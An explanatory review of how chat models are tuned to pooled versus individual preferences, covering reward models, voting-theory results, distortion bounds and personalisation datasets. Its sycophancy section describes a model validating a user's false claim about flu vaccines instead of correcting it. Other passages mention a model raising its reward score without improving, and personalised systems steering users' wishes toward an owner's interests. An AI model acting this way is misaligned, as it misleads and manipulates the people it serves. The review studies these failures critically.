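# Language models that adapt to the individual user versus models tuned to average preferences

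## How a chat model gets its style, and where the individual user comes in

By default, chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer most people in much the same style. That style comes largely from training in which people compare responses and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. When the developer pools many people's judgments into one standard, the result is an *average-preference model*. An *adaptive model* changes its responses based on known or inferred information about the user. That information may include a *preset*, a response style the user picked from a menu.

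Suppose a nurse and a twelve-year-old each ask a chat model how a vaccine works. A good answer for the nurse might use "antigen" and "memory B cell" without explaining them, compare mRNA vaccines with inactivated ones, and mention who should avoid which. The child's answer would probably be a third as long, and might liken the vaccine to a wanted poster that lets the body recognise a germ it has never met. The two answers would have hardly a sentence in common, but both have to describe the same mechanism correctly. Even the child's answer shouldn't include "vaccines stop you getting ill", which is shorter than the truth but wrong, because vaccinated people can still fall ill.

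### Preference tuning

A language model begins as a program that continues text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model at this early stage. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had received the further training that turns such a model into an assistant, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

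Part of that change comes from showing the model many questions with good answers, which teaches it to reply at all. Preference tuning comes afterwards and has more effect on its manner. It starts with an annotator, who reads a prompt and two replies and marks the better one. For a user who is panicking about a presentation, Lambert compares a brisk reply (practise, sleep, stop overthinking) with one that opens with sympathy. Neither is objectively correct. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns that people make these judgments under instructions and time pressure, that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and that an annotator may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong.

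The developer then fits a *reward model* to the comparisons. This is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number, r. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, connects those numbers to people's choices:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

If the two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers response a is one half. If a scores 1 point higher, the chance rises to 73 per cent, and if it scores 3 points higher, to 95 per cent. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score leaves the prediction unchanged. Training adjusts the reward model to give a high probability to the choices that annotators made. For each pair, the penalty is −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). The penalty is about 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher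 than the rejected one and about 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower, so training corrects the reward model most strongly on the pairs it ranks the wrong way round.

Finally, the chat model writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning changes the chat model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers also limit this step because r only approximates what people want, and a model pushed too far can raise its score without getting any better. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model. As *TLRS-DPO* (2026) explains, it scores a response by how much more likely the tuned model is to produce it than the starting version, and trains directly on the preference pairs.

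The score, r(x, y), depends on the prompt x and the response y but not on the person judging. The annotator who likes the nurse's answer and the one who likes the child's answer both train the same r. Gârbacea (2026) points out in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that this treats their disagreement as noise. However, anything about the person that appears in x can change the score, and most annotators would presumably prefer the simple answer if the prompt said "I'm twelve". Even an average-preference model can therefore respond to what a user tells it.

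### Five places for the user

Putting the person back in can happen during training, in the text that the model receives, or in the product's settings.

| Where the user enters | Who decides what changes | Data needed | Can the user see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward weights or parameters for each user | The training procedure | That user's own comparisons or ratings | Hardly; it is a set of numbers |
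| User profile in the prompt | Whoever writes the profile, user or developer | A description of the person | Yes if the user wrote it, often not otherwise |
| Stored memory | Mostly the software, sometimes the user | Past chats, and in some products files or linked apps | In part |
| Current conversation | The model, from cues in the messages | The messages alone | Not normally |
| Preset | The user, from options the company wrote | None | Yes |

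Separate reward weights repair the formula directly. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, write the reward for user i as

r_i(x, y) = w_i1 φ_1(x, y) + … + w_iK φ_K(x, y)

where every user shares the base reward functions φ and only the weights w belong to user i. For illustration, say that one base function scores technical detail and another scores plainness (the real ones come out of training and carry no such labels). A technical answer about vaccines gets 2 for detail and 0 for plainness, and a plain answer gets the reverse. With weights of 1 and 0.2, the nurse's totals are 2 and 0.4, and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that she picks the technical answer 83 per cent of the time. A child with weights of 0.1 and 1 picks it 14 per cent of the time.

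The weights are hard to learn because one person supplies only a few comparisons, and parameters trained from scratch on so little data overfit to the accidents of those few choices. Cai and colleagues therefore learn a shared set of starting weights from many users, chosen so that a few small adjustments are enough to fit them to a new user.

Putting a description of the user in the prompt avoids retraining the model. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) contains sample instructions for a model that receives such a description. One version allows the model to personalise the framing and examples of a factual answer, even where the core is the same for everyone. A stronger version tells it to tailor the emphasis too and, if none of the stored facts applies, at least to match its tone and level of detail to how the user is known to communicate. The user may never read either version. OpenAI's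 *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, notes that users may not be aware of an application developer's instructions.

Stored memory builds a profile of the user over time. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have it, according to *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026). ChatGPT's first version, in April 2024, depended on strong cues such as a request to remember a trip. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes its replacement, a background process introduced in April 2025 and since expanded, which builds a picture of the user from many past chats without being asked. Users can read and correct a summary of that picture, but OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that both the summary and the list of sources that may appear under a response are incomplete.

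Even with memory off and no profile, a model can infer a good deal about a user from their messages. A person who asks about "contraindications", for example, has probably had some medical training. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) uses the term *implicit personalisation* for a model inferring a user's background from such cues and changing its response accordingly. These inferences leave a trace inside the network, and *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes a prototype that reads a chatbot's internal representation of the user and displays four of the user's attributes in real time. Ordinary products have no such display, and participants in *Beyond PII* (2025), a user study, did only slightly better than chance at telling which personal attributes a model could infer from a text. One such attribute is *perceived ability*,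 the education, expertise or understanding that a model attributes to a user, whether or not the attribution is right.

Presets require no information about the user. The company writes a few response styles in advance, and the user picks one, as several commercial assistants now allow. Presets are coarse, because users can choose only from the styles the designers thought of.

### Guessing and choosing

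*Inferred adaptation* is adaptation based on the system's own guess about the user, rather than on an explicit choice such as picking a preset or typing "explain it as you would to a twelve-year-old". Both can produce the same answer, but when the guess is wrong, the user has more trouble finding the cause. A tired nurse who asks about vaccines in a message full of typos might get an answer meant for a child. Because she sees only that answer, she may conclude that the model knows little about vaccines. If she had picked a "simple" preset by mistake, she would at least know to check that setting.

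In some mixed cases, the user supplies a preference but doesn't choose when it applies. For example, a user mentions being vegetarian while planning a dinner, and a month later the software applies that to a question about meal preparation. OpenAI draws a similar distinction between custom instructions, which are direct guidance from the user, and memory, which develops across conversations. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counts personal memory stores among the tools that give users some agency over a model, but notes that most users have little influence on the design of these systems.

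### Wording, selection and facts

"Style" is an imprecise term in this literature. Lambert uses it for the manner of a response, closely related to tone or format, and illustrates format with two answers to a question about sleeping better. The short one, from an early language model, recommends a regular bedtime, no late caffeine and a dark, quiet room. The richer one has headings and bullet points, but it also adds morning light, less alcohol and a suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble persists, so the two answers differ in content as well as format.

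Wording and tone cover vocabulary, warmth, sentence length and layout. Selection is how deep an answer goes and what it leaves out, and factual claims are what it states as true. Selection causes most of the trouble, because an answer can omit a warning even if every sentence in it is true. The answer to the child about vaccines can safely omit refrigeration temperatures, but a model could harm an adult by inferring little schooling from their spelling and leaving out the advice to mention a past severe allergic reaction.

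OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes defaults that a model may adjust based on context from those that only an explicit instruction can change. Tone and style can shift without an explicit request. In the 2025 version of the Model Spec, for example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing, and user history is among the cues that can have this effect. Truthfulness and objectivity require an explicit instruction to change and should not "quietly drift based on vibes".

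Gârbacea is stricter about facts. Under this approach, called *bounded personalisation*, factual accuracy and safety-critical information must be the same for everyone, whatever a user says they prefer, while tone, format, verbosity and calibration to the user's expertise may vary freely. The two positions differ when a user openly asks for a slanted account. OpenAI's defaults allow one within its safety limits, while Gârbacea's rule forbids any that is inaccurate. Both positions are less clear about which details a reply should include. Gârbacea's rule would presumably protect the allergy warning as safety-critical. It is less clear whether the rule protects ordinary useful detail, such as the mention of a clinician in the sleep answer, since less verbose replies leave such detail out.

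### Sycophancy

Adaptation can also go wrong when a model shifts its answers towards what the user already believes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines *sycophancy* as inappropriate agreement, in which a model validates a claim, a preference or a self-assessment when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. A grader, itself a language model, first labels the user's claim as valid, refuted or contested, for example, and then places the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Omission has its own step, closer to validation than a neutral reply is. The grader matched the majority of three human raters on 92 per cent of 299 test items, which is good enough for comparing models, though the raters were three of the paper's own authors.

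In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) count a response as sycophantic only if the user has expressed a belief, preference or self-image, the response moves towards it, and the move damages what they call epistemic integrity, such as factual grounding or appropriate correction. A friendly tone or an adapted style does not meet the second condition on its own. They do not require a factual error, so groundless praise can qualify. Their evidence that people can apply these conditions consistently is limited so far to a 48-item pilot.

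Suppose the nurse writes, "As a nurse, I know the injected flu vaccine can give people flu." This is false, because the vaccine contains no live virus. Her profession is a cue under Li and colleagues' rule, and replying in clinical vocabulary is a harmless way to adapt to it. But the reply is sycophantic under either definition if it discusses how to manage post-vaccination flu, or changes the subject without correcting her. A reply that corrects her is not sycophantic, whether its tone is warm or blunt.

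## Theory: what averaging loses and when adapting recovers it

An average-preference model gives each response a single score even when annotators disagree about which response is better, so fitting the model means combining their conflicting preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that these scores rank responses by *Borda count*, a rule from voting theory. A response's Borda count is its average win rate, the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen rival response. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that developers end up with this rule even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's preferences.

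### Pooled comparisons as a vote

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model that can give any response any score. Fitting ends when no small change to a score would reduce the penalty, which for response a means that

Σ_c 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(c)))) = Σ_c P(a preferred to c)

where c runs over the other responses. The left side adds up the win rates that the reward model predicts for a, and the right side adds up the actual ones. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted total, and the predicted totals equal the actual totals, so ranking by score is the same as ranking by Borda count. Only the totals have to match, however, and the prediction for a particular pair can be badly off.

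Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. If everyone votes on every pair, red gets 7 votes (five against green and two against blue), blue gets 6 and green gets 2. Red therefore receives the highest reward, although three of the five people like blue best. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the same votes shows where the error goes:

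| Pair | Actual share | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

Red's average is 70 per cent in both columns, as the theorem requires, but the model predicts the wrong winner between red and blue.

Without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two. Green's presence changes the winner even though nobody prefers green to red. In a real dataset, whatever other responses the developer happened to sample play the role of green. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user, in which raising a third response's share of the sample from 2 to 4 per cent reverses the order of the other two. Even unlimited comparisons would not prevent the reversal.

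Borda count also rewards dishonest voting, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If two of the three people who like blue best pretended to prefer green to red, red would fall to 5 votes and blue would win with 6.

A more serious loss is the strength of people's preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American school pupils on college admissions and learns from their feedback. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose the information is a small nuisance to 80 per cent of customers, worth −1, and worth +20 to the rest. Its average value is 3.2, but the chatbot learns to leave it out because four out of five customers prefer answers without it.

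Comparisons alone are generally not enough to determine average utility. Suppose that in one population, half the people gain 3 from response b instead of a, while the other half lose 1. In a second population, half gain 1 and half lose 3. Response b is better on average for the first population and a for the second, but if people choose the response they prefer, the votes split evenly in both. Pooling everyone's comparisons does rank responses by average utility when individual tastes vary around each response's average like random noise, with the same distribution for every response. This seems to describe small differences in taste well, but it poorly describes the nurse and the child, who differ systematically about technical answers.

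A reward model can at least detect that people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one to output a spread of scores instead of a single number, using comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. The responses explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on the helpfulness data, 77 per cent when it was trained only on the harmlessness data, and 53 per cent when it was trained on both without labels. Such a model can flag a contested response, but it cannot identify which user wants which answer.

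### Distortion

How much can pooling cost? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure it by adapting a concept from voting theory. They give each user i a utility u_i(a) between 0 and 1 for every response a, and assume that the user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with β(u_i(a) − u_i(b)) in place of the difference between scores. The number β sets how closely choices follow utilities. At β = 5, a user picks the better of two responses 99.3 per cent of the time if their utilities differ by 1, and 62 per cent of the time if they differ by 0.1. The *distortion* of a training method is the worst value, over all possible populations of users, of the ratio

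(average utility of the best single policy) / (average utility of the trained policy)

A policy is a rule for choosing responses, possibly at random, and a single policy treats all users alike. A distortion of 2 means that, for the worst-case population, training produces a model with half the average utility of the best shared model.

If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

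(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. *Nash learning from human feedback* achieves this floor. Instead of fitting scores, it looks for a policy that no other policy would beat in a vote between their responses. In the colour example it answers blue. If the majorities run in a circle, with red beating blue, blue beating green and green beating red by equal margins, it gives each answer a third of the time.

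| Method | If the model may move freely from its starting version | If it must stay close |
|---|---|---|
| Standard preference tuning | At most the square of the floor (about 6.4 at β = 5); at least about β when β is large | Can grow exponentially with β, or without limit for some ways of sampling pairs |
| Nash learning | The floor | The floor |

Standard tuning here includes direct preference optimisation. The right-hand column is the realistic one because developers do limit how far tuning can move a model. In Gölz and colleagues' bad case, nearly all comparisons are between response a or b and a third response, c, which the starting model almost never produces. Tuning can't move the model far enough to produce c, so the choice between a and b depends on how each did against c. A tiny minority that loves b can lift b's score above a's, even though a is far better on average.

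That case now looks less typical than it did in 2025. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses annotators compare and those the starting model produces. When the two match and the developer caps extreme rewards, the distortion of standard tuning grows only in proportion to β, which is within a constant factor of the floor. A developer who collects fresh comparisons of its own model's responses therefore risks much less distortion than one who reuses comparisons of another model's responses.

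The floor remains because anonymous single comparisons don't show how much people care. Suppose that β = 5 and that 9.2 per cent of users value response a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the others value a at 0 and everything else at 0.04. The first group picks a 99.3 per cent of the time, and the others, who are nearly indifferent, pick it 45 per cent of the time. Across all users, a wins half of its comparisons, as does every other response, so the data give no reason to choose it. Yet its average utility is 0.092, about 2.5 times the 0.036 of each other response. The first group cares 25 times as much as the others do, but the comparisons understate this difference because no one can pick a more than 100 per cent of the time.

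Several comparisons from the same person would help, because someone who picks option a every time it appears probably cares about it. With enough comparisons, a developer could estimate each user's utilities directly. Shirali and colleagues show that even pairing each comparison with one other from the same annotator allows a partial correction. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) addresses the question in its title for rankings of whole models, where each comparison costs money. However, Gölz and colleagues find that extra comparisons don't lower the floor for either standard tuning or Nash learning, since neither method uses information about who made which choice.

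### Serving groups separately

A perfect distortion of 1 would still leave many users poorly served, because the benchmark is a single policy. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two responses and two equally common types of user, where each type values a different response at 1 and the other at 0. Any single policy has an average utility of 1/2, while a policy that gives each type its favourite has an average of 1. No improvement to a shared model, including better data or a better voting rule, can close this gap.

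Brodkey and colleagues' own method learns one policy whose responses depend on the groups a user belongs to, again from one comparison per user. The groups can overlap, so a user might be both a nurse and a beginner in statistics. With enough data, the method reduces every group's distortion to the floor or below, measured against the best single policy for that group. A group's distortion approaches 1 if nearly all its members share a favourite response. If group membership is unrelated to what people want, the floor stays the same.

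Small groups have a weaker guarantee, because the error for a group depends on how many of its members are sampled. A group that makes up 1 per cent of users needs about fifty times as much data overall as one that makes up half. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning. That is a clear improvement, but choosing among four coffees is much easier than choosing among all the possible answers to a question.

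### Learning each user's weights

The developer has to specify groups in advance. The reward with separate weights for each user, r_i(x, y) = w_i · φ(x, y), avoids this, but the developer then has to estimate the shared features φ and every user's weights together, using only people's choices.

In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) asks when a model can adapt to individual users without making mistakes indefinitely. He measures mistakes by *regret*, the total reward that users lose over time when the model's top recommendation isn't their best answer. Kang proves that if the users are diverse enough, regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. If they aren't, regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds for a broad class of learning methods.

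"Diverse enough" means that users' weights must cover every direction among the features that could change somebody's best answer. A simpler condition, which is sufficient, uses the matrix

G = average over users of w_i w_iᵀ

and requires vᵀGv > 0 for every non-zero v. Since vᵀGv is the average of (w_i · v)², this says that no combination of features leaves every user indifferent. Take the nurse's weights for technical detail and plainness, 1 and 0.2, and the child's, 0.1 and 1. With one of each, G has a determinant of 0.24 and passes. With two identical nurses the determinant is 0, because their choices reveal the sum of detail and 0.2 times plainness but never the two separately.

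That gap in the model's knowledge might not harm the nurses, so the full condition covers only rival models whose weights are close to the true ones but whose recommendations are worse. Among these models, the average of gᵀGg must not shrink to zero, where g is the error in a rival model's features. Otherwise, a seriously wrong model could fit people's choices almost as well as the right one.

The theorem has several assumptions:

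- There is a fixed, finite set of users, and the system knows which of them made each choice.
- Choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, or its extension to more than two options.
- The true rewards belong to the family of models that the developer is fitting, and that family is mathematically well behaved (compact and continuous).
- Each user's best answer beats the runner-up by at least some fixed margin.

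The last assumption is strong for chat, where a user may barely notice the difference between the two best answers. Kang argues that a developer can treat imperceptible differences as ties. The first assumption excludes new users, the people a deployed assistant knows least about.

Kang's evidence comes from simulations that satisfy these assumptions. With ten simulated users, regret accumulated early and then levelled off. He says diversity is equally necessary when a developer trains once on a stored dataset, but his theorem for that case doesn't list it among its assumptions, so it's unclear how much diversity adds there. He acknowledges that experiments comparing personalised rewards with pooled ones have had mixed results.

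### Acting on an uncertain guess

A model that has learned what each kind of user wants must still infer which kind it is serving. Suppose that 60 per cent of users want an answer of 100 words, 40 per cent want 400, and each user's loss is the squared difference between the length they want and the length they get. The best single length is the average, 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 400 = 220 words. The loss is then 120² = 14,400 for each user in the first group and 180² = 32,400 for each user in the second, with an average of 21,600 across all users.

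A model that guesses the user's group and uses that group's length has zero loss when the guess is right and a loss of 300² = 90,000 when it is wrong. If e is its error rate, the average loss is 90,000e, which is below 21,600 only if e is less than 0.24, so guessing right three times out of four is not quite enough.

A model can do better by hedging. If it estimates that a user wants the long answer with probability p, the length that minimises expected loss is 100 + 300p, and the expected loss is 90,000 × p(1 − p). Suppose the available cues divide users into two halves, and 20 per cent of the first half and 60 per cent of the second want the long answer.

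| Approach | First half gets | Second half gets | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One length for all | 220 words | 220 words | 21,600 |
| Guess and commit | 100 words | 400 words | 27,000 |
| Hedge | 160 words | 280 words | 18,000 |
| Hedge with overconfident probabilities (10% and 90%) | 130 words | 370 words | 22,500 |

The same cues make the result worse in the second row and better in the third. Hedging can never do worse on average than the single length if the probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that 60 per cent of the users to whom the model assigns a probability of 0.6 want the long answer. A model with useless cues would assign everyone 0.4 and give everyone 220 words, which is the single length. In the last row, the probabilities are not calibrated, and the model adjusts the length in the right direction both times but goes too far, so it does worse than the single length.

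An answer of medium length is a good hedge only because squared loss makes one large miss worse than two moderate ones. Shirali and colleagues describe a case where the middle option is worse on average. One type of user values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. A second type reverses the values for long and short, and a third values medium at 1 and the others at 0. If the types are equally common, long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33, and medium ones have an average of 1. Borda count still ranks medium first, narrowly. The rule is still to choose the answer with the lowest expected loss, but for users like these that answer may be one of the extremes.

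### Is personalisation a Pareto improvement?

Gârbacea claims that personalisation is a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes some people better off and nobody worse off. This is a stronger claim than saying that it improves the average. In her account, users with minority tastes get much better service, and those who agree with the majority lose nothing.

Adapting leaves no one worse off if the system knows what each person wants. In the length example, giving everyone the length they asked for reduces every error to zero. But when the system has to infer what people want, adapting can leave some of them worse off. Under calibrated hedging, a user in the first half who wants 400 words gets 160 instead of 220, which raises the squared error from 32,400 to 57,600. A user in the second half who wants 100 words gets 280, which raises it from 14,400 to 32,400. Together these users make up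 30 per cent of the population, even though the average squared error has fallen by a sixth. Calibration protects the average, but not people who differ from others with the same cues, such as an expert who writes like a beginner. A preset comes closer to a Pareto improvement because anyone who likes the default can keep it, although users still have to find the setting and know what suits them.

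Gârbacea also appeals to Arrow's impossibility theorem. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that when there are at least three options, no method of combining individual rankings into a collective ranking can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that the order of two options should not depend on a third, which Borda count violates in the colour example. Gârbacea grants that the theorem doesn't apply directly to preference tuning, because it concerns rankings and preference tuning fits continuous scores to noisy choices. But she still takes from it that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral about values.

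That weaker point still holds, but it supports personalisation less than it first seems to. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof that *maximal lotteries*, the voting rule behind Nash learning, satisfy a version of Arrow's main conditions when the outcome can be random. A chat model already samples its responses at random, so the impossibility is partly avoidable. Personalisation also requires collective choices. Even under bounded personalisation, someone has to decide what counts as accuracy or safety and what counts as style. Gârbacea suggests settling this through open deliberation that people can contest, which is itself a way of combining conflicting views.

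Gârbacea answers several objections, three of which bear directly on the theory. One is that average-preference models are already good enough, since hundreds of millions of people use them and most seem satisfied. She replies that these users have nothing to compare their model with, and that high overall satisfaction can hide a badly served minority. Both points are fair, but neither shows that the hidden loss is large. In the length example, the loss depends on how much people's preferences differ. If the two groups wanted 200 and 250 words, the average loss at the best single length would be only 600, and personalising the length would hardly be worth the effort. Oko and colleagues' result strengthens the objection a little, because it suggests that standard tuning often comes reasonably close to the best shared model. But the result doesn't apply to the further gap between the best shared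 model and separate ones.

According to the shared-standards objection, a model that behaves differently for everyone is hard to audit, regulate or hold to account. Gârbacea calls this a false dichotomy, because style can vary while the standards stay fixed, and adds that today's shared models are already inconsistent across users. Personalization and shared standards are therefore compatible in principle, but it is harder to check that the standards stay fixed. To check whether a model always gives the warning about severe allergic reactions, an auditor could test a shared model once for each question, and a model with six presets six times. With inferred adaptation, the warning might disappear only for some combination of spelling, vocabulary and remembered facts that the auditor never tried. Shirali and colleagues allow that a single policy may be preferable where a common standard of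 truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

Finally, preferences may be too unstable to learn, because people's wishes change with mood, context and the wording of a question. Gârbacea answers that some preferences, such as communication style, are fairly stable, while others, including how much information a person wants, should depend on the situation. She concludes that models need a more sophisticated picture of preferences. The length example partly supports her. Suppose a stored profile correctly records everyone's usual choice, but each person wants the other length one time in four. Always following the profile now gives an average squared error of 22,500, slightly more than the 22,275 from the best single length, which has moved to 235 words. Choosing a length between the two, closer to the person's usual choice, lowers the error to 16,875. An unstable preference can therefore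 still be worth learning, so long as the model treats the profile as evidence about the present request and not as an instruction. Gârbacea also recommends that an unsure model ask the user. For something as simple as length, asking would usually be less trouble for the user than the errors from either method.

All of these calculations take people's preferences as given and count satisfying them as success. Gârbacea herself warns that a personalised system could gradually shift what its users want towards whatever suits its owner, or satisfy their present tastes so well that they stop reconsidering them. Distortion and regret would miss both harms, because they are calculated from whatever preferences people have. They would also miss sycophancy. If a user enjoys groundless praise, a model that learns to supply it makes no mistake by Kang's measure.

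## Training experiments: fitting models to individual preferences

The theory leaves open how much people's preferences differ in practice and whether a model can learn one person's preferences from the few choices that person supplies. Experiments on these questions need data that records who made each choice, which ordinary preference datasets rarely do. Two public datasets include this information, and researchers have used them and several smaller ones to tune models to individuals.

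### Datasets that record who chose

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023, each person filled in a survey about their background and what they wanted from an AI, then held about six conversations with chatbots. Two could be about anything, two were about the person's values, and two were about something controversial. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The dataset contains 68,371 rated responses, each linked to a profile of the person who rated it.

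People agreed about some qualities more than others. They rated the importance of an AI being factual at 89 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 16. They rated the importance of it reflecting their own values at 54, with a standard deviation of 26. No single model was the favourite of most people. In the American sample, even the most popular model would rank first only 45 per cent of the time against three randomly chosen models, compared with 25 per cent by chance. However, that figure reflects both people's preferences and random variation in the answers, because each model gave only one answer to each opening message.

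Participants wrote their own messages, so when two people score similar answers differently, the cause could be the person or the question. To separate the two, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues looked for groups of near-identical messages, such as those from seven religious and seven non-religious participants who asked whether God exists. People's preferences still differed when the question was the same.

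The Community Alignment dataset, introduced by Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, addresses this problem. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose the best of four responses each time. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of responses, whereas PRISM has one person per prompt. The typical annotator supplied 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM.

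The four responses in each set had to differ in ways people care about, and Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary sampling doesn't ensure this. They surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries, using everyday prompts and responses written to express different values. A grieving person, for instance, might prefer an answer that draws on their faith or a secular one. Within each country, people differed widely in whether they chose traditional or secular values, and security or self-expression. The 21 models they tested nearly always gave secular, self-expressive answers in English. These answers matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences. Four answers sampled from one model included a traditional one only 15 per cent of the time.

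Annotators can't reveal a preference for an answer that nobody shows them, so in practice the responses must be diverse as well as the users, which was Kang's condition. Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four responses together that represented different values, which raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60 per cent. They then tested whether tuning could teach a model a particular set of values, using a language model to pick whichever response fitted those values better. Models fine-tuned on ordinary samples beat the original model only about half the time, while those fine-tuned on the more varied samples beat it about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. The preference in this test was artificial and perfectly consistent, so the result shows what a model can learn from varied data but doesn't measure how strongly real people hold such preferences.

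### How much the individual adds

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed PRISM by comparing responses to the same opening message, which removes differences between prompts. Other things being equal, an answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale.

The bonus for length depended on both the request and the person. It was 1.7 points larger in conversations about controversial topics, and it grew by 1.4 points for each standard deviation in the length of the user's message. Some participants asked for shorter answers in written feedback on their other conversations, and each additional standard deviation of such feedback was associated with a bonus 0.8 points smaller. This evidence suggests that the situation matters at least as much as the person, but the comparison doesn't fully divide the variance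 between them. It probably also understates personal differences, because the software that searched the feedback missed about four in five requests about length.

A more practical measure is how much personal information improves prediction. Chen and colleagues predicted which of two responses a participant would rate higher in a conversation kept out of the training data. The most useful personal information raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, or about one extra correct prediction in 770. A better model of everyone's pooled judgments raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

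Participants differed consistently in how much they rewarded several features, especially length, but a typical participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate those differences well. A developer with hundreds of conversations per user could estimate them better.

The type of information about a user also matters. Participants who said they cared more about a quality, such as creativity, didn't reliably favour responses with the textual features researchers had chosen to represent it, though they did favour models that other participants saw as strong on that quality. Participants' requests for shorter or longer answers did predict how they would rate length in later conversations. A profile entry such as "wants shorter answers" is therefore more useful for deciding length than "values factual answers".

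### Turning choices into a personal model

For most of these methods, each training record contains a prompt, a chosen response, a rejected response and an identifier for the person who chose. The methods differ in how they condense each person's records.

*Variational preference learning* (VPL) represents each user by a list of numbers, z, whose meanings nobody specifies in advance. As Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, describe it, an encoder network reads pairs of responses that the user has judged and infers z from them. The reward model then scores a response using z as well as the prompt. In the standard variational approach, the encoder outputs a probability distribution q over possible values of z, and training maximises

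E_q[Σ log P(chosen preferred to rejected, given z)] − KL(q ‖ p)

The first term is large when the inferred z explains the user's choices. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a penalty that grows as q moves away from p, a starting distribution that all users share. The penalty keeps q close to p when there are only a few choices to learn from. For a new user, the system only has to run the encoder on some of their choices and store the result.

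A factorised reward gives each user a few weights on shared features, as in the example of the nurse and the child. PReF, the method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), finds these features from users' choices between responses. It arranges the choices in a table with a row for every pair of responses and a column for every user. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a large table by a few patterns, gives each pair a short list of feature differences and each user a weight for each feature. These serve as starting values for a model that can compute the features of new responses.

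For a new user, the features stay fixed and only the weights need fitting. LoRe, a similar method, requires the weights to be positive and add up to one, so each user's reward is a weighted average of shared rewards. In Ma, Zhang and Zhao's comparison, PReF stored sixteen numbers per user and LoRe stored eight.

Even a single weight can overfit a user's choices. Suppose a user picks the more technical of two answers, and the answers differ by 2 on technical detail. Without a penalty on large weights, the best-fitting weight is infinite, because a larger weight always makes the observed choice more probable. Subtracting w²/2 from the log-probability, where w is the weight, gives a weight of 0.52 and a 74 per cent predicted chance of the same choice next time. After five such choices in a row, the weight rises to 1.06 and the prediction to 89 per cent. The increase reflects the additional evidence,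 even if the user's tastes have not changed.

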